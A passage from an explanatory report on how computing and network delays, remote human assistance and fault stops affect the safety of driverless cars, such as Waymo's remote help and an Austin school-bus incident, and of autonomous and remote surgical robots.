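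As the blackout continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. For any system that relies on remote help, staffing for an ordinary day won't be enough during a power cut, because many cars will need help at once.

### Where a car can safely stop

In the minimal risk condition described earlier, a car that can't continue comes to a stable stop. How safe this is depends on where the car stops. A robotaxi at the kerb of a quiet street can wait for an hour, but one in the middle of a junction blocks traffic within seconds and could delay an ambulance, making someone's emergency worse.

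The danger of an unexpected stop depends mostly on the speed of the traffic behind. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but 97 metres from 100 km/h. Most drivers on a city street will see a stationary car in time, but a driver on a motorway may come round a bend or out from behind a lorry and first see the car from less than 97 metres away. An unexpected stop is dangerous even in slow traffic if somebody is following closely, as the simulations of lost connections showed.

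In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many had braked unexpectedly, and human drivers also get hit from behind, so this is only weak evidence that automated cars may surprise the drivers following them.

In early 2026, seven driverless-vehicle companies answered questions from Edward Markey, a US senator, about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if a driverless truck's request for help went unanswered, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe similar fallbacks for a lost connection. Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place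 to pull over. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they ask for help. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the company may send someone out.

Sometimes a car stops in the wrong place. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained employees move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. As a last resort, Tesla staff can take control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it out of a bad position at up to 10 mph. Because they are driving remotely, delays again affect steering, but at 10 mph a car moves only 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

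### How long remote help takes

Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collects the delays that the companies reported. They are one-way delays, so a question and its answer take about twice as long to cross the network:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | not given |
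| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and the company doesn't report how much longer. A car moving at 25 mph travels 2.8 metres in 250 ms, so Waymo's comparison with the blink of an eye, which takes 100 to 400 ms, is not reassuring.

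The person who answers adds far more delay than the network. Waymo told the senator in its letter that the whole exchange, from the car's request to the answer, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If it takes five seconds, a car at 25 mph would travel 56 metres. Having all of the staff in the United States would shorten the exchange by about 0.2 seconds, because the Philippine connection is 100 ms slower each way. At any moment, about 70 people are on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This works if few cars need help at the same time, but many needed it during the blackout.

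### Is advice a form of driving?

The companies argue that these delays have little effect on safety because their staff give advice and do not drive. The car's computer keeps steering, braking and detecting obstacles while it waits, and it can reject the advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The company also reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. Zoox accepts that its staff may see an outdated picture, but says the car would not act on advice that conflicts with its actual surroundings.

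This argument is sound for avoiding collisions, as long as the onboard system works as described. When a child runs into the road, the car must respond within a fraction of a second, and no company in the group relies on a remote person for that. Deciding whether to drive around a parked lorry can take longer, provided the car is somewhere it can wait. Designs that pair a slow model with a fast one divide the work in the same way, but here a person takes the place of the slow model.

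Markey's office is not convinced, and its report maintains that in a dangerous situation "every second — or millisecond — counts". The report cites research finding that a 300 ms delay could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established such a limit for remote advice. The research on driving can't establish one, because a steering correction that arrives 300 ms late can make a car swerve, while a late answer about a parked lorry usually just means a longer wait.

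The report's other objections are stronger. A car that pulls over when it can't reach anyone still depends on remote help to finish its journey, and the plan assumes that it can find a safe place to stop by itself. No federal standard limits delays, so each company appears to have chosen its own limit. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence, although Waymo trains them in local American road rules. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether remote staff handle only rare, unusual situations or are a routine part of the driving, or estimate how quickly a citywide disruption would overwhelm the staff.

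### The school bus in Austin

In one incident, a car followed wrong advice from a remote assistant, and delay had little to do with it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, which occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped, as Texas law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

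Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The assistant was in Michigan, so the longer delay to the Philippines was not a factor. An outdated picture is unlikely, because four other vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped and before the assistant replied, and even the worst delay in the table is far shorter than that interval. The assistant more likely misread the picture or the question, though NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

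The car did not reject the answer, even though it had already stopped for the bus. Perhaps its check on remote advice mainly looks for obstacles, and the lane past the bus was clear. The car did not need to move yet. It was stopped legally where other drivers should have stopped too, and it could have stayed there until the bus folded in its stop arms. Long waits for an answer caused trouble during the blackout, but this car would have been safer if it had never received one.

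Waymo had already tried to fix a related fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, or were about to stop, and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo said all the affected cars had new software by mid-November 2025. The incident in Austin came two months later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another there on 25 March 2026. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA announced on 9 November that it was investigating whether the update had worked, since most of the violations it knew of had happened afterwards. In one earlier case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

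### What crash rates can prove about the hardware

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of any driverless fleet. In figures from early 2026, which cover about 127 million miles in four cities, Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The last two columns below follow from the published percentages and differences, so they are approximate:

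| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 90% | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 173 | 211 | 38 |
| Any injury | 81% | 411 | 507 | 96 |
| Pedestrian injured | 92% | 48 | 52 | 4 |
| Cyclist injured | 83% | 28 | 34 | 6 |

The difference in injury crashes is much too large to be luck. The figure for serious injuries is less precise because it depends on only about three crashes, which is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 70% to 98%. Deaths are even rarer, at roughly one for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so 127 million miles are not enough for a useful comparison.

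Waymo supplies the mileage and does the analysis, although it has to report crashes to NHTSA and does not ask the agency to keep its descriptions of them secret. It also decides where and when its cars drive. When San Francisco's streets became chaotic during the blackout, Waymo sensibly took its cars off them, so its record is missing some of the hardest miles, which some people still had to drive. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show how its cars would do at motorway speeds, where a car travels farther during the same latency.

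Crash rates also leave out some of the harm that late or wrong decisions cause. A car that blocks a junction or passes a school bus doesn't appear in the table unless someone crashes.

Even so, the record is good evidence that the computers in these cars are fast enough for most situations on the streets where they drive. A car that routinely reacted too late would hit far more pedestrians than the table shows. The record is also some evidence about rare delays. At an average of 20 mph and ten decisions a second, 127 million miles would involve about 230 billion decisions. If one in a billion came dangerously late, there would have been about 230 late decisions. But a two-second delay on an empty street harms nobody, so the cars could have had many delays like that without a crash.

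The crash rates don't show how much the computer contributes to safety. Waymo's cars also avoid drunk and tired driving, have sensors all around, and, according to the company, keep strictly to speed limits. A car that drives more slowly can also work with a slower computer. Uber's replay of the Tempe data suggests how much difference software alone can make. Uber's earlier record shows that a history with few collisions is weak evidence of safety in rare situations. A test car had hit something in only two of the 37 incidents before the crash, although the software could not handle a pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk.

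Waymo's crash figures apply to its own combination of sensors, software and computers, and they don't include response times. They therefore don't show that a carmaker could match Waymo's success by putting a large reasoning model on a chip like Thor. To judge the hardware by itself, an outsider would need a record of its slowest response times, which a regulator would also need for a safety case.

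## Remote and automated operations on patients and tissue

A car that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance or surprise the driver behind. When a surgical robot stops, the patient is often no worse off, and the surgeon can wait while somebody fixes the fault. Surgery can't pause during bleeding and a few other moments, but these make up a small part of most operations.

### Which parts of an operation can wait

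To remove a tumour from a kidney, a surgeon must first separate the kidney from the surrounding fat and other tissue. If the instruments stop during this phase, the patient spends slightly longer under anaesthetic, but little else changes. Surgeons often stop anyway to clean the camera, change an instrument or discuss the next cut.

The surgeon may then clamp the kidney's artery to keep the kidney from bleeding while the tumour is removed. A common rule of thumb is to release the clamp within 25 to 30 minutes, because the risk of lasting damage grows with time. If cutting and stitching take 20 minutes, that leaves 5 to 10 minutes for interruptions. A computer that took an extra second over each of 100 decisions would use less than two of those minutes.

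Stitching is riskier to interrupt, because tissue near the lungs keeps moving. At 15 breaths a minute, tissue that moves 10 mm does so in two seconds. If a robot freezes with a needle halfway through the tissue, the tissue pulls against the needle and can tear. Letting go of the needle or giving way to the pull would be safer. The anaesthetist can also pause the ventilator briefly.

Severe bleeding leaves the least time. A kidney receives about half a litre of blood a minute, so a cut through its artery could release roughly that much. At that rate, an adult would lose two of their roughly five litres in four minutes, which is life-threatening. The surgeon loses sight of the cut much sooner, because the same flow, about 8 millilitres a second, covers a patch 5 cm square to a depth of 1 cm in three seconds.

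| What the robot is doing | What happens if it holds still | Roughly how long it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Separating still tissue | longer anaesthetic | minutes |
| Working on a kidney with its artery clamped | kidney goes without blood | what is left of 25 to 30 minutes |
| Driving a needle through breathing tissue | tissue pulls against the needle | a second or two |
| Operating when a major artery is cut | blood hides the cut, then the loss threatens the patient's life | seconds to find the cut, minutes to close it |
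| Holding a bleeding vessel shut | bleeding stays under control | many minutes |

The patient would lose about 2.5 millilitres of blood during an extra 0.3 seconds of computing in such a bleed. That loss hardly matters by itself, but if an AI takes several seconds to detect the bleeding, the source may no longer be visible.

*Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system that steered a needle through the lung using respiratory gating, acting only at a chosen point in each breathing cycle. At 15 breaths a minute, that point comes every four seconds, so even a slow computer could have its next step ready in time.

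### What happens when the robot stops

After a fault, surgical robots typically lock their arms in place. The staff can then clear the fault and carry on, or take the instruments out, move the robot aside and finish by hand. If the robot was using electric current to cut, the current has to stop too, or the instrument will keep burning the tissue it touches.

In the fourth rabbit operation by Yee and colleagues, safety software stopped the robot at handover because one arm's position would have taken it past its joint limits. The AI model never moved an instrument. The team completed the appendectomy by hand, and the rabbit survived.

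*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a longer stop. A veterinarian was using an experimental console to remove a live pig's gallbladder when the feedback from the robot beside the animal stalled. Restoring it required a software restart and took 3.7 of the 32.5 minutes of robotic surgery.

This one operation with a prototype gives a rough idea of how long a restart can take, though not of how often hospital robots fail. If a kidney were clamped, a 3.7-minute restart would use up about an eighth of the half hour. If the kidney's artery were cut and nobody pressed on it, the patient would lose about 1.9 litres of blood in that time. A faster AI chip would not shorten such a stall. The patient depends on a person at the table who can press on the vessel within seconds, through an opening that the robot isn't using.

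The paper reasonably leaves the stall out of its analysis of hand movements. To judge how dangerous faults are, however, hospitals would need to record how long each one lasted and what the robot was doing at the time, because a simple count combines harmless stops with deadly ones.

They would also need to pool their records. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with the da Vinci robot in 2025, according to Yee and colleagues. If one in 10,000 stalled as the pig's did, that would be about 315 stalls a year, but a hospital doing 500 robotic operations a year would see one only about every 20 years.

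### Operating from another continent

In 2001, a surgeon in New York used a remotely controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* (Qureshi, Manalastas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the operation took 54 minutes, with an average delay of 155 ms. Data for the robot's movements had reserved capacity and high priority on the line, which helped protect it from other traffic.

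Later teams have performed longer and more difficult operations. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* (Chia, Suda and colleagues, 2024) describes three operations in which surgeons in Singapore removed part of a pig's stomach in Japan. EMJ's *Robotic Telesurgery Connects Surgeons 3,200km Away* reports a 2026 operation in Brazil to reduce the stomach of a 50-year-old patient with severe obesity.

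Light travels about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, which sets a minimum for the round trip:

| Operation | Distance one way | Minimum round trip | Reported delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal, New York to Strasbourg | about 7,000 km | 70 ms | 155 ms | successful |
| Three stomach operations on pigs, Singapore to Japan | about 5,000 km | 50 ms | 107 ms | no complications during surgery |
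| Stomach reduction, Brazil | 3,200 km | 32 ms | under 35 ms | no complications |

The Brazilian figure is so close to the minimum that it is probably a one-way delay, or at least excludes the video processing and the robot. The delay in the pig operations was 77 ms for the network plus 30 ms for processing. This exceeded the 100 ms maximum that Chia and colleagues had aimed for, but the operations went smoothly.

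They also tested their other networks, with delays of up to 132 ms, by having three surgeons tie stitches in a practice model. The surgeons were no slower on the slowest network and, if anything, found it less stressful. They used the networks in a fixed order, though, and had had the most practice by the time they reached the slowest.

The pig operations had three backup networks, and surgeons beside the animal could take over. The Brazilian team also had a redundant connection. Neither team reports an interruption, so these operations don't show how well the backups would have worked.

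They also provide little evidence about rare failures. A connection that failed once in every 1,000 hours would be alarming for a hospital that used it every day, but the three pig operations lasted just under nine hours in total, so they would have had a 99% chance of encountering no failure. Even if all 108 operations in Wang and colleagues' pig study had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.7%.

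The published cases are probably better than average, too. Teams announce a first operation when it succeeds, and they prepare for it with expert surgeons and special network connections. Chia and colleagues' surgeons had also practised the whole operation remotely on a synthetic model. Because the team euthanised the pigs immediately after surgery, a slow leak from the new join between stomach and intestine would not have had time to appear.

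### Gallbladder surgery by SRT-H

A remotely controlled robot can look automated. Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reports that humanoid robots controlled by surgeons removed gallbladders from live pigs. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial surgical robots as Level 0, meaning they have no autonomy.

The best-known exception in research is the system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which controlled a da Vinci robot during one part of gallbladder surgery on organs from dead pigs. The robot had to put three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut each one between the clips. It did this on all eight gallbladders without anyone correcting it.

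SRT-H consists of two AI models. As *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains, the first, the planner, processes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It then writes an instruction for the next step, such as "grab gallbladder". If it detects that the robot has made a mistake, it instead writes a correction, such as an instruction to move the right arm to the right. The second model turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

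Both models learned from recordings of people operating the robot. The team deliberately included recordings that began with a tool in a bad position, such as a clip applier beside its target, and showed the robot how to recover. Videos on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the system missing the gallbladder with its gripper, overshooting with a clip and nearly clipping both tubes at once, then correcting each mistake. According to ZME Science, the system corrected itself about six times per gallbladder.

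This ability to recover matters because small risks add up over a long procedure. Clipping and cutting take 17 steps. If the robot failed at one step in 100, it would complete all 17 only 84% of the time. It would have a 25% chance of completing all 136 steps on eight gallbladders, so the perfect record doesn't rule out that failure rate.

The planner chose the right correction only 70% of the time in tests. That was good enough on a removed organ, presumably because a wrong correction wastes only a few seconds and the planner can try again. In a living patient, a badly placed clip could let the artery bleed, and the next image might show only blood. The team tested the system with red dye on the tissue, but dye changes the colour of the scene without continuing to flow as blood would.

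SRT-H took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon. The comparison involved only one surgeon, and the team had modified the robot's instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same organs. Axel Krieger, one of the developers, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot slowly so that people could step in. The figure therefore doesn't show how fast the computer could go.

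Clipping and cutting are also only the middle of the operation. A surgeon first has to separate the gallbladder from the liver, and someone has to take it out afterwards. People also loaded new clips and changed the robot's tools.

### Automated surgery on living animals

Before SRT-H, robots had operated on living animals without a surgeon guiding every movement. Yee and colleagues mention STAR, which stitched bowel together using markers on the tissue and hand-written planning software. They also mention a system that learned in simulation and then held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal.

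A robot tested on rabbits appears to be the first whose trained AI model used electric current to cut living tissue. In each of the three completed appendectomies, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed control to the model. The robot then gripped the appendix, lifted it, brought in the second instrument and cut. This took 15 to 34 seconds, including 3 to 5 seconds with the current on. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

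The robot could switch on the current only if the model output the command twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, and the operator allowed it. Requiring a second command delays the current by a fraction of a second, which is reasonable to avoid an accidental burn.

Wu and colleagues automated a task that is easier to pause. Their robot steered a bronchoscope, a thin tube with a camera, through the airways of a live, breathing pig. It reached all seven targets and stopped, on average, 4.9 mm from where a senior doctor had stopped. A junior doctor stopped 3.9 mm from the same points. The robot took 417 seconds on average, the junior doctor 334 and the senior doctor 177.

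In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) automated a surgical assistant's job. The surgeon points at a piece of bowel, and the robot grips it, waits for the surgeon to grip the other end, pulls the bowel straight and holds it. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial bowel and 12 of 15 on bowel from dead pigs. The researchers also show two successful runs in live pigs, but give no success rate for living tissue and plan a full test later. The robot spends much of its time holding still, so a pause would often do no harm.

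### What holds automated surgery back

The computer is not the main obstacle for any of these systems. Yee and colleagues' model took a median of 23.5 ms to respond on a desktop graphics card, and 95% of its responses took less than 60 ms. Adding the camera and arm delays to the median gives about 164 ms. But the robot spent 0.6 seconds making three movements before it used a new plan. If something changed just after the camera took an image, the arm could take about three quarters of a second to react, and computing would account for only 3% of that time.

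Planning more often made this robot perform worse in simulation. When it made a new plan after every movement instead of every third one, the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry hole rose from 19% to 69%. A faster chip would make such frequent planning easier, but the model would first have to work well at that rate.

Delays in the training data hurt performance far more than computing time did. The sensor recording the depth of the surgeon's instrument lagged 325 ms behind the one recording its angle. When the researchers corrected for this before training, the robot lifted the tissue in 13 of 16 simulated runs, compared with 3 of 16 without the correction. The usual measure of accuracy on recorded data didn't reveal the problem, and the model trained without the correction scored slightly better on it.

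The bronchoscope's model took only 6 ms per decision, or less than two seconds for a whole trip of about 241 movements. Wu and colleagues attribute the robot's slowness to a three-second safety window for each movement. The robot can't have waited the full three seconds every time, because 241 such windows would take 12 minutes and the average trip took seven. Even so, safety precautions, rather than the chip, evidently limited the robot's speed.

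Their system did have to wait for a computer at some branches and other confusing points, where it consulted a large AI model that understands images and text. In an artificial airway, trips averaged 433 seconds with a clean lens and 386 seconds with a smeared one. The researchers attributed the longer time with a clean lens mainly to longer calls to the large model and a slower network. The bronchoscope could stay still during these calls, but a robot that relied on a large model to find the source of bleeding could not just stop and wait for the result.

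Errors in seeing and interpreting the scene caused more failures. In lungs from dead pigs, the bronchoscope got lost when mucus stuck to the lens or bubbles hid the airway. Mazza and colleagues' robot sometimes failed to grip the bowel in live pigs because it couldn't judge depth well enough. The rabbit robot relied on the surgeon to identify the phase of the operation because its own estimates, based on endoscope images that differed from those in its training, matched the surgeon's only 25% of the time.

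Mazza and colleagues compared their model, which has 53 million weights and ran 27 times a second, with two larger ones. π0.5, with 4 billion weights, ran 10 times a second, and SmolVLA, a smaller relative, ran 3.3 times a second. Neither larger model completed the task once in 20 attempts. The artificial bowel hardly moved and the robot mostly waited for the surgeon, so speed can't explain a complete failure, and the comparison isn't a good argument for faster chips. The researchers blame a lack of training examples for models of that size. The test may also have been unfair to the larger models, which normally receive the position of the robot's arm but got a row of zeros instead.

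The small model also did much better with more data. On the same kind of chip, it succeeded in 45% of attempts with 30 demonstrations, 60% with 60 demonstrations, and 85% with 120. SRT-H needed far more data. *ImitateCholec*, a public collection of recordings of the same gallbladder steps, contains over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, or about 20 hours, for one phase of one operation.

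Recordings from dead tissue may not be a good substitute for recordings from living tissue. Yee and colleagues trained their model on 849 demonstrations from live rabbits, with and without first training it on dead ones. The earlier training noticeably reduced the model's errors when they used a quarter of the live demonstrations, but barely at all when they used the full set. Recordings of emergencies such as a cut artery will be the hardest to get, because surgeons won't cause them deliberately.

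Approval will take time too. In July 2025, Krieger said the next step for SRT-H was testing on live pigs, followed by a first study in people and an application to regulators. Krieger expected simpler functions to arrive first, as brake and parking assistants did in cars. American regulators had already approved a camera that follows the surgery by itself, and automated suction or tissue holding might come within a few years.

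Until robots are reliable enough to work unsupervised, the supervising surgeon's reaction time will limit how fast a robot can safely move. Yee and colleagues capped their robot's speed at 50 mm a second, less than half the top speed of the surgeons it learned from. If the surgeon needs 0.6 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the robot, the instrument can travel 30 mm at that speed, compared with 3 mm at 5 mm a second.
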